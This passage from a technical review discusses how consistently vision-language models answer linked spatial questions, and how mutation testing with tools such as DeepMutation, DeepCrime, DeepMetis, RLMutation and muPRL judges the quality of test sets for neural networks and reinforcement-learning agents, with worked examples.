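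Newer models still contradict themselves more about directions than about distances. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) let models move through photographs of real rooms before answering linked questions. One check had the model estimate two distances and also pick the greater one. The other had it answer as if standing at one object and facing another, then with the two objects swapped. A lamp on the left from the first position must be on the right from the second. The table shows how often the answers conflicted. On the ideal route, the model received every view it needed.

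| Model | Distances, own exploration | Directions, own exploration | Directions, ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.0% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.9% | 36.7% | 26.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.0% | 90.6% | 84.9% |

Random answers would conflict in about 75% of the direction checks, so these checks are also harder to pass by luck. There were only 53 of them, and a check counted only if the model answered both questions, so small differences in the results mean little.

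InternVL3.5-8B, which MetaSpace also tested, is far behind the newer commercial models. The strongest of these give far fewer conflicting answers when they have all the views, which suggests that many of their remaining conflicts come from views they never found or no longer had. On a sample of questions that came with the necessary views, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.1% and people scored 82.5%. MetaSpace's gap between 0.52 and 0.96 is therefore probably out of date for the best models, at least when somebody chooses the views for them.

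### False alarms and fixed answer formats

Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 randomly chosen violations by hand and found nine false alarms, a precision of 99.1%. All nine came from the two relations with a tolerance, depth and size, and none from combined directions. Precision was much higher than the 66% for AutoMT's traffic rules because "A is east of B" and "A is west of B" cannot both be true, whereas drivers can disagree about how much to slow down in snow. The paper gives little detail on how the reviewers judged each case.

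The fixed answer format might also lower the scores. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems. Asking for a set format lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, but did not lower it for three recent commercial ones. Letting a model reason freely before formatting its answer recovered most of the loss. The loss can be severe when the model cannot reason first. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard maths problems fell to 10% when it had to put its answer straight into a function call. A looser format lowered its accuracy by 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

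Xu and colleagues did not measure this effect. They argue that the format restricts only the final answer, not the reasoning. However, they tested step-by-step reasoning as something added to the standard GPT-4o agent, so the models may not have had room to reason in the main experiment. Adding it raised GPT-4o's score on one skill from only 0.11 to 0.15, so a lack of room to reason probably explains little of its failure on that skill.

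### Drawing a map first

All six models scored below 0.35 on judging directions after a change of viewpoint. In a typical question, the agent is given a description of a room as seen from the door, turns, and must say where the window is relative to the kettle. Xu and colleagues examined 100 of the errors and found that most arose when the model converted a direction from one viewpoint to another.

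MetaSpace then asked GPT-4o to place the objects on an 11-by-11 grid, with itself at the centre, before answering. Its score rose from 0.11 to 0.45. The gain is large, but the score measures only consistency. Any set of positions on a grid satisfies transitivity and symmetry, so a model that drew an arbitrary map and read all its answers from it would score 1. The experiment also covered only one model and one skill.

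Tests that compare answers with the truth show mixed results. In *Thinking in Space* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy in comparing distances rose from 46% to 56% with a map it had drawn itself, and to 66% with the true map. *Answer Self-Consistency with Margin-Triggered Question Re-Arbitration for the CVPR 2026 VidLLMs Challenge* (2026) reports no consistent benefit on videos with abrupt cuts and camera movements.

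*Spatial Harness* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated the map from the reasoning by loading the map into a physics engine, which calculates distances and views exactly. Qwen3.5-27B answered 52.7% of questions correctly without a map or the engine. With the engine, it answered 41.3% correctly using a map it had drawn itself and 98.3% using the true map. The engine's calculations always agreed with the map, so a wrong map produced answers that were consistent but less accurate than the model's unaided ones.

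Developers can use consistency to train models as well as test them. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) uses agreement between answers to related questions as a training signal. It first excludes pairs to which the relation does not apply, such as a question about a "big black bear" after the picture's colours have been inverted. Even with valid pairs, rewarding agreement alone would reinforce consistent mistakes as much as correct answers, so such training also needs some questions with known answers.

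## Damaging the network to judge the tests: DeepMutation and its successors

Xu and colleagues needed five reviewers and five other benchmarks to estimate how many errors MetaSpace missed. Mutation analysis can also show what a set of tests misses, because the tester already knows which faults are there.

### One changed operator

Suppose an online shop works out a bill with the line `total = price + delivery`. A mutation tool replaces the plus sign to produce the mutant `total = price - delivery`. A test with a price of 20 and free delivery returns 20 from both programs, so the mutant survives. A test with a delivery charge of 5 returns 25 from the original and 15 from the mutant, which kills it. The rule "replace plus with minus" is a *mutation operator*, and the *mutation score* is the share of all mutants that the tests kill. Developers can also use a surviving mutant to see which test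 to add.

Some mutants always behave like the original program, so no test can kill them. For example, a program that returns the larger of two numbers might contain the line "if a > b, return a, otherwise return b". Changing > to ≥ has no effect on the output, because the two conditions differ only when a and b are equal, and then both branches return the same value. Testers have to leave these *equivalent* mutants out of the score.

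A high score is useful only if tests that detect artificial faults also detect real ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, trace the belief that they do to two assumptions from the 1970s. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so their mistakes are small. The other, the *coupling effect*, is that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple errors will also catch more complex ones. Several studies of ordinary software support the link between mutants and real bugs.

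Changing an operator works less well for a neural network. The program that trains it is short and mostly calls a software library. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report in *DeepMutation* (2018) that even a slight change often makes that program crash or the training visibly fail, and such a mutant is useless for judging the tests. The network's behaviour comes from its training data and weights, so testers have to put the faults there. Panichella and Liem argue in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) that the classical assumptions of mutation testing do not simply carry over. Nobody writes a weight by hand, so a slightly wrong weight does not correspond to any mistake a competent programmer might make.

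### Faults before and after training

DeepMutation has 16 mutation operators, half for use before training and half for use afterwards.

| Stage | Target | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | training data | duplicate, mislabel, delete, reorder or add noise to some examples |
| Before training | training program | remove a layer, add a layer, or remove a layer's activation functions |
| After training | weights | add random noise |
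| After training | neurons | shuffle a neuron's incoming weights, block its output, reverse its sign, or swap two neurons |
| After training | layers | switch off a layer, add one, or remove its activation functions |

Each mutant of the data or the training program requires a full training run. Damaging a trained network takes very little time, so a tester can make many more mutants that way.

The ordinary mutation score is of little use here. A test set of thousands of pictures nearly always contains at least one that a mutant gets wrong, so almost every mutant would count as killed. Ma and colleagues therefore count the classes in which a mutant fails. A test set kills class c of a mutant if it contains a picture that the original network correctly assigns to c and the mutant does not. The score is

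score = (killed classes, summed over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

In an invented example, a network sorts pictures into stop signs, give-way signs and speed limits, and correctly classifies 30 test pictures, ten of each kind. Mutant A gets one stop sign and one give-way sign wrong, and mutant B gets three stop signs wrong. The tests killed two classes of A and one of B, so the score is 3 / (2 × 3), or 50%. The ordinary score would be 100%, because the tests detected both mutants. The 50% score is lower partly because no speed-limit picture exposed a fault. Those pictures may be too easy, or the damage may not have affected speed limits. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) complain in *D-Score* that mutation scores for networks do not make clear what the tests are testing.

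Ma and colleagues tried the method on two networks that read handwritten digits and one that classifies small colour photographs. They damaged about 1% of the data, weights or neurons at a time and discarded any mutant network that got more than 20% of the pictures wrong. They then compared test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes with sets in which about 80% of the pictures came from one class. The evenly drawn sets scored higher in every comparison.

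This is a weak test of the method, because a score that counts classes is bound to be higher for sets that cover them evenly. The mutants' average error rate, which doesn't depend on counting classes, was also higher on the even sets, but sometimes only slightly. For one digit network damaged after training, it was 4.55% on the even set and 4.30% on the uneven one.

### Killing a healthy network

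Training usually involves random choices, such as the initial weights, so a developer who trains the same network twice gets two networks that disagree on some pictures. Suppose each network misclassifies 100 of 10,000 pictures of digits, and they share 60 of these mistakes. The second network then gets 40 pictures wrong that the first gets right. If those 40 include every digit from 0 to 9, DeepMutation's formula gives the second network a score of 100%, although nobody has damaged it.

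Ma and colleagues reduced this problem by fixing the random choices, so that repeating a training run produced the same network. But removing 1% of the data changes which pictures the network learns from at each step. Training can then take a different course, so part of the resulting difference is still due to chance.

Mutants made after training largely avoid the problem, because the tester compares each one with the network it came from. The result may still depend on which trained copy the tester started from and which weights the tool happened to damage.

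### DeepCrime: real faults and twenty trainings

In 2020 Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing groups of trained networks instead of single ones. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) built a mutation tool on this idea. They took the faults it injects from three studies of real mistakes, which drew on Stack Overflow questions, GitHub bug reports and interviews. They left out faults that crash the program, since any test would detect those. This left 35 operators, and the tool implements 24 of them. The faults include wrong labels, missing data, a badly chosen learning rate and too little training.

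DeepCrime trains the original 20 times and each mutant 20 times, then measures the accuracy of every copy on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if the difference meets two conditions:

- It is statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the fault had no effect.
- It is large enough, with a *Cohen's d* of at least 0.5.

Cohen's d compares the difference with the usual variation between copies:

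d = (average accuracy of the originals − average accuracy of the mutants) / standard deviation

In an invented example, the originals average 98.0% and the standard deviation in each group is 0.4 points. A mutant that averages 97.6% has a d of 1.0 and a p of about 0.003, so the test set kills it. A mutant that averages 97.8% has a d of 0.5, which is just large enough, but its p is about 0.12, so it survives.

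With 20 trainings per group, an ordinary comparison becomes significant only when d reaches about 0.64, so the limit of 0.5 has little effect at DeepCrime's default settings. It would start to matter with more than about 32 trainings per group, because differences below 0.5 could then be significant. At the 5% significance level, a test set will also kill about one harmless mutant in 20 by chance.

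Many faults come in different strengths, and the score accounts for this. In an example from the paper, the tester deletes between 0% and 99% of the training data. The training data kills every mutant with more than 5% deleted, while the test set kills only those with at least 25% deleted. The test set's score is therefore (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05), or 0.79. Humbatova and colleagues use the training data as the reference because a network is most sensitive to the examples it learned from.

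*DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) explains how DeepCrime finds these limits. DeepCrime first tries deleting 99% of the data. If the test set kills that mutant, DeepCrime tries 49.5% and keeps halving the remaining range. This saves many training runs, but it assumes that a stronger fault is always easier to detect.

Humbatova and colleagues applied DeepCrime to five systems. Most of its operators produced mutants that the training data could kill but that were not trivial, meaning that they failed on fewer than about 90% of the training examples. DeepCrime also distinguished weak test sets from strong ones much better than DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that damages networks after training. Jahangirova and Tonella had earlier found that the mutation score distinguished weak test sets from strong ones better than neuron coverage did.

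The weak test sets in these experiments came from removing the most revealing inputs, such as pictures the network was unsure about. A slight fault is most likely to change the network's answer on those pictures. The results therefore show that the score responds to a shortage of borderline cases, but they give less evidence that it would reveal other gaps, such as a lack of rain in a driving test set.

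### Making inputs that kill the survivors

Riccio and colleagues built DeepMetis, which generates new test inputs to kill the mutants that a test set has missed. They tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits and one that estimates where an eye is looking. The original test sets already had mutation scores of 100% and 92.5%, so the researchers weakened them first. For the digits, they kept only 4,813 pictures that the network classified with complete confidence.

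The weakened test sets failed to kill 109 mutants, including a digit-recognition network trained with almost 90% of its pictures missing. The training data could not kill 80 of the 109 either, so the researchers discarded those as "likely equivalent". They used 22 of the remaining 29.

The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start from varied pictures that the original network handles correctly.
2. Alter each one slightly. DeepMetis represents digits as curves and moves one point on a curve. For eyes, it changes settings such as the head angle or the light in the program that draws them.
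3. Run the new picture on one copy of the original and five copies of the mutant.
4. Save the picture if the original is right and at least one mutant copy is wrong.
5. Continue from pictures that bring the mutants closer to a mistake or that differ most from those already saved.

Suppose the picture shows a 3, and a mutant gives 3 a confidence of 0.55 and 8 a confidence of 0.40, a margin of 0.15. If moving a point changes the confidences to 0.48 and 0.46, the margin falls to 0.02. The search favours the new picture even though the mutant still classifies it as a 3.

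For digits, this step relies on an invariance relation, namely that an altered picture of a 3 still shows a 3. Somebody has to confirm this for each new picture, so fewer pictures mean less work. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Digits: score | Digits: new pictures | Eyes: score | Eyes: new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test set alone | 2% | 0 | 29% | 0 |
| DeepMetis, five mutant copies | 89% | 19 | 68% | 517 |
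| DeepMetis, one mutant copy | 86% | 25 | 40% | 306 |
| DLFuzz | 85% | 91 | not applicable | not applicable |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 8 | 33% | 76 |

The gains are large, but on the digits DLFuzz, a fuzzer that alters pixels to raise neuron coverage, came close to DeepMetis, and the difference was statistically significant for only 2 of the 12 mutants. DeepMetis's main advantage on the digits is that it needs about a fifth as many pictures. For eyes, using five mutant copies instead of one raised the score from 40% to 68%, probably because a picture tuned to one trained copy often fails to expose the others.

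Riccio and colleagues also checked whether the new inputs detect faults that the search had not targeted. They set one mutant aside and added the inputs generated for mutants from other operators to the test set. The enlarged set killed the mutant they had set aside in 82% of attempts. This is encouraging, but the comparison is with a test set they had deliberately weakened by removing pictures. Putting some of those pictures back would probably have helped too, since the full digit set scored 100%.

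### Agents that learn by trial and reward

A controller trained by reinforcement learning, usually called an agent, is tested in situations where it has to act, such as a pole leaning at a certain angle on a moving cart, rather than on a fixed set of labelled pictures. All these tests run in a closed loop.

*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) presented RLMutation, a tool with 11 operators. Some corrupt what the agent observes or the reward it receives, as a broken sensor might. Others imitate programming mistakes, such as failing to record that an attempt has ended. The researchers used two tasks, balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, and trained 20 agents for each combination of task, learning algorithm and fault.

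They found that the number of killed mutants depends heavily on the definition of killing. For one pole-balancing algorithm, they applied three definitions to the same agents and the same 12 mutants:

| Definition of killing | Mutants killed |
|---|---|
| The mutant earns less than 90% of the healthy agent's reward in at least 80% of pairs | 6 |
| The rewards of the two groups differ by a statistical test like DeepCrime's | 8 |
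| Healthy and mutated agents differ more from each other than healthy agents do among themselves | 10 |

Tambon and colleagues regard the third definition as an improvement because it kills more mutants, but the evidence for some of these kills is weak. For example, the mutant that doesn't record the end of an attempt fell below 90% of the healthy reward in only one of 20 pairs. The method also draws groups of ten repeatedly from the same 20 agents, so the extra measurements add no new information. Comparing two groups of healthy agents in the same way would show how often the method reports a kill when there is no fault.

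The researchers then combined faults in pairs. Fewer test situations killed the pair than killed at least one of its parts in 6 of 12 cases under the second definition and 16 of 23 under the third. Two faults can therefore partly hide each other, which is a problem for the assumption that tests for simple faults will also catch complex ones.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *muPRL*, took their faults from 2,787 online posts and code changes by developers who use standard reinforcement learning software. They derived 15 operators and implemented eight. The operators include stopping the training early, exploring too little and giving future rewards the wrong weight. Besides the pole and the lander, they tested on parking a car and controlling a simulated humanoid, which is the closest of these tasks to robot control.

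They trained ten pairs of agents, each with an original and a mutant trained on the same random starting situations. For each pair, *Fisher's exact test* compares how often the two agents fail. The tests kill a mutant if the failure rates differ significantly in at least half of the pairs, leaving out pairs in which the mutant did better than the original. The table shows the average share of killed pairs for easy and hard starting situations. *Sensitivity* is the difference between these two shares divided by the share for hard situations, averaged over the operators.

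| Task | Learning algorithm | Easy tests | Hard tests | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | DQN | 66% | 71% | 0.11 |
| Pole | PPO | 45% | 55% | 0.18 |
| Lander | DQN | 31% | 77% | 0.60 |
| Lander | PPO | 8% | 73% | 0.90 |
| Parking | SAC | 20% | 95% | 0.80 |
| Parking | TQC | 3% | 53% | 0.96 |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0% | 17% | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | TQC | 5% | 10% | 0.50 |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that their mutants distinguish strong tests from weak ones, especially in complex tasks. In the pole-balancing and lander tasks, RLMutation's mutants had a sensitivity of at most 0.04, because both easy and hard tests killed more than 80% of them.

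In the humanoid results, the hard tests missed 83% of the damaged pairs with one algorithm and 90% with the other. Sensitivity was still 1.00 because the easy tests killed none of them, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the hard tests caught most of the damage.

The hard tests also had two advantages. Thomas and colleagues chose them with a network trained to predict the failures of the particular mutant under test, which a tester looking for an unknown fault could not do. They also used 100 hard situations but only 50 easy ones. If the original fails in 2 of 50 situations and the mutant in 9, Fisher's test gives p = 0.051 and the mutant survives. At the same failure rates over 100 situations, p is about 0.003 and the mutant is killed. So part of the gap may come from the number of tests rather than their difficulty.

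### Using mutants to judge oracles and relations

Mutants can also help a tester choose between test oracles. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021), Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella collected 126 measures of driving quality from the literature on human drivers and checked how well they match people's opinions of self-driving cars. Jahangirova said in a later keynote, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*, that the researchers used mutation testing to turn the best of these measures into oracles that detect faulty driving.

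Suppose a car steered by a sound network never strays more than 0.6 metres from the centre of its lane in 20 drives, but strays by up to 1.8 metres when steered by the network's mutants. A limit of 0.7 metres would raise no false alarms in these drives and would detect every mutant that lets the car stray further. The tester can repeat this for other measures, such as how abruptly the car steers, and keep those that detect the most mutants. Testers could also use this procedure to set the tolerance of a metamorphic relation, which they often choose by judgement.

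Researchers have also used mutants to evaluate metamorphic testing itself. Ahmed and colleagues cite 2011 work by Xie and others that applied mutation analysis to metamorphic testing of machine learning. The MarMot experiments did this for driving, with the badly trained networks as mutants. MarMot's detection rates for these mutants cover only networks that drove off the track or road, so they are little evidence of how well it detects milder faults.

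DeepCrime's definition of killing relies on accuracy, which requires labels. A tester without labels could evaluate a metamorphic relation by replacing accuracy with the violation rate. If 20 copies of a sound network violate a rain relation in 8% of pairs on average and 20 copies of a mutant violate it in 13%, the relation may have detected the fault, provided the rates vary little between copies.

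The tester should count a mutant as killed only if its violation rate increases significantly. A mutant that always steers straight ahead has a violation rate of 0%. This differs significantly from 8%, so a statistical test that ignores the direction of the change would count the mutant as killed even though it never violated the relation.

### Mutants that seem harmless

Riccio and colleagues discarded some mutants as likely equivalent, and some of these probably did behave like the original. But their rule depends on average accuracy, so it can also discard mutants with rare but serious faults.

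Suppose a driving network is trained on 50,000 pictures, of which 50 show snow. A mutant trained without those 50 may get all of them wrong, which would lower its accuracy on the full 50,000 by only 0.1 percentage points. In many networks, accuracy usually varies more than that between trained copies. DeepCrime would then classify the mutant as likely equivalent, although a car that can't drive in snow has an obvious fault. Calculating accuracy separately for each kind of weather would help reveal the fault.

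### Realism and cost

Ma and colleagues state that they did not design DeepMutation's operators to imitate human mistakes. DeepCrime's do, but an operator with a realistic description may still produce unrealistic behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compared mutants with real faults. They took faulty programs and their corrected versions from four public collections, made mutants of the corrected versions, and recorded which test inputs detected which faults.

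The paper uses two measures. *Coupling strength* is the share of mutant-killing inputs that also detect the real fault. *Intersection over union* is the number of inputs that detect both the mutant and the fault, divided by the number that detect either. The paper uses probabilities instead of counts because each network is trained several times. Suppose 10 inputs kill a mutant, 40 detect the real fault, and 8 do both. The coupling strength is 80%, but the intersection over union is 8/42, or 19%. An input that kills this mutant will usually expose the real fault too, but most of the inputs that expose the real fault do not kill the mutant.

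On both measures, mutants made before training were consistently closer to real faults than those made afterwards. This makes sense because mistakes such as wrong labels or a poor learning rate affect the network through training. The study covered only classification, so the result may not hold for steering networks or robot arms. Real faults are also hard to collect. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examined how real the faults in such collections are, and Ahmed and colleagues report that only 52% of them could be reproduced.

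The more realistic mutants also take far longer to produce. With DeepCrime's default of 20 trainings per network, testing one mutant from each of its 24 operators takes 500 training runs, including 20 for the original. That is about three and a half days for a network that trains in ten minutes, or 19 years on the same equipment for one that trains in two weeks. Ahmed and colleagues cite two studies of damaging networks after training instead. One found that MuFF, a tool that does this, produces mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime and is only slightly less sensitive to the quality of the tests. The other found that mutation after training is about 150 times faster.

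Repeating the full training of a large vision-language-action model hundreds of times is hardly practical, but many users fine-tune such a model on demonstrations from their own robot. A tester could give some of those demonstrations wrong instructions or leave out some scenes, then repeat only the fine-tuning. The resulting mutants would represent mistakes that users might make, though not faults in the original training.
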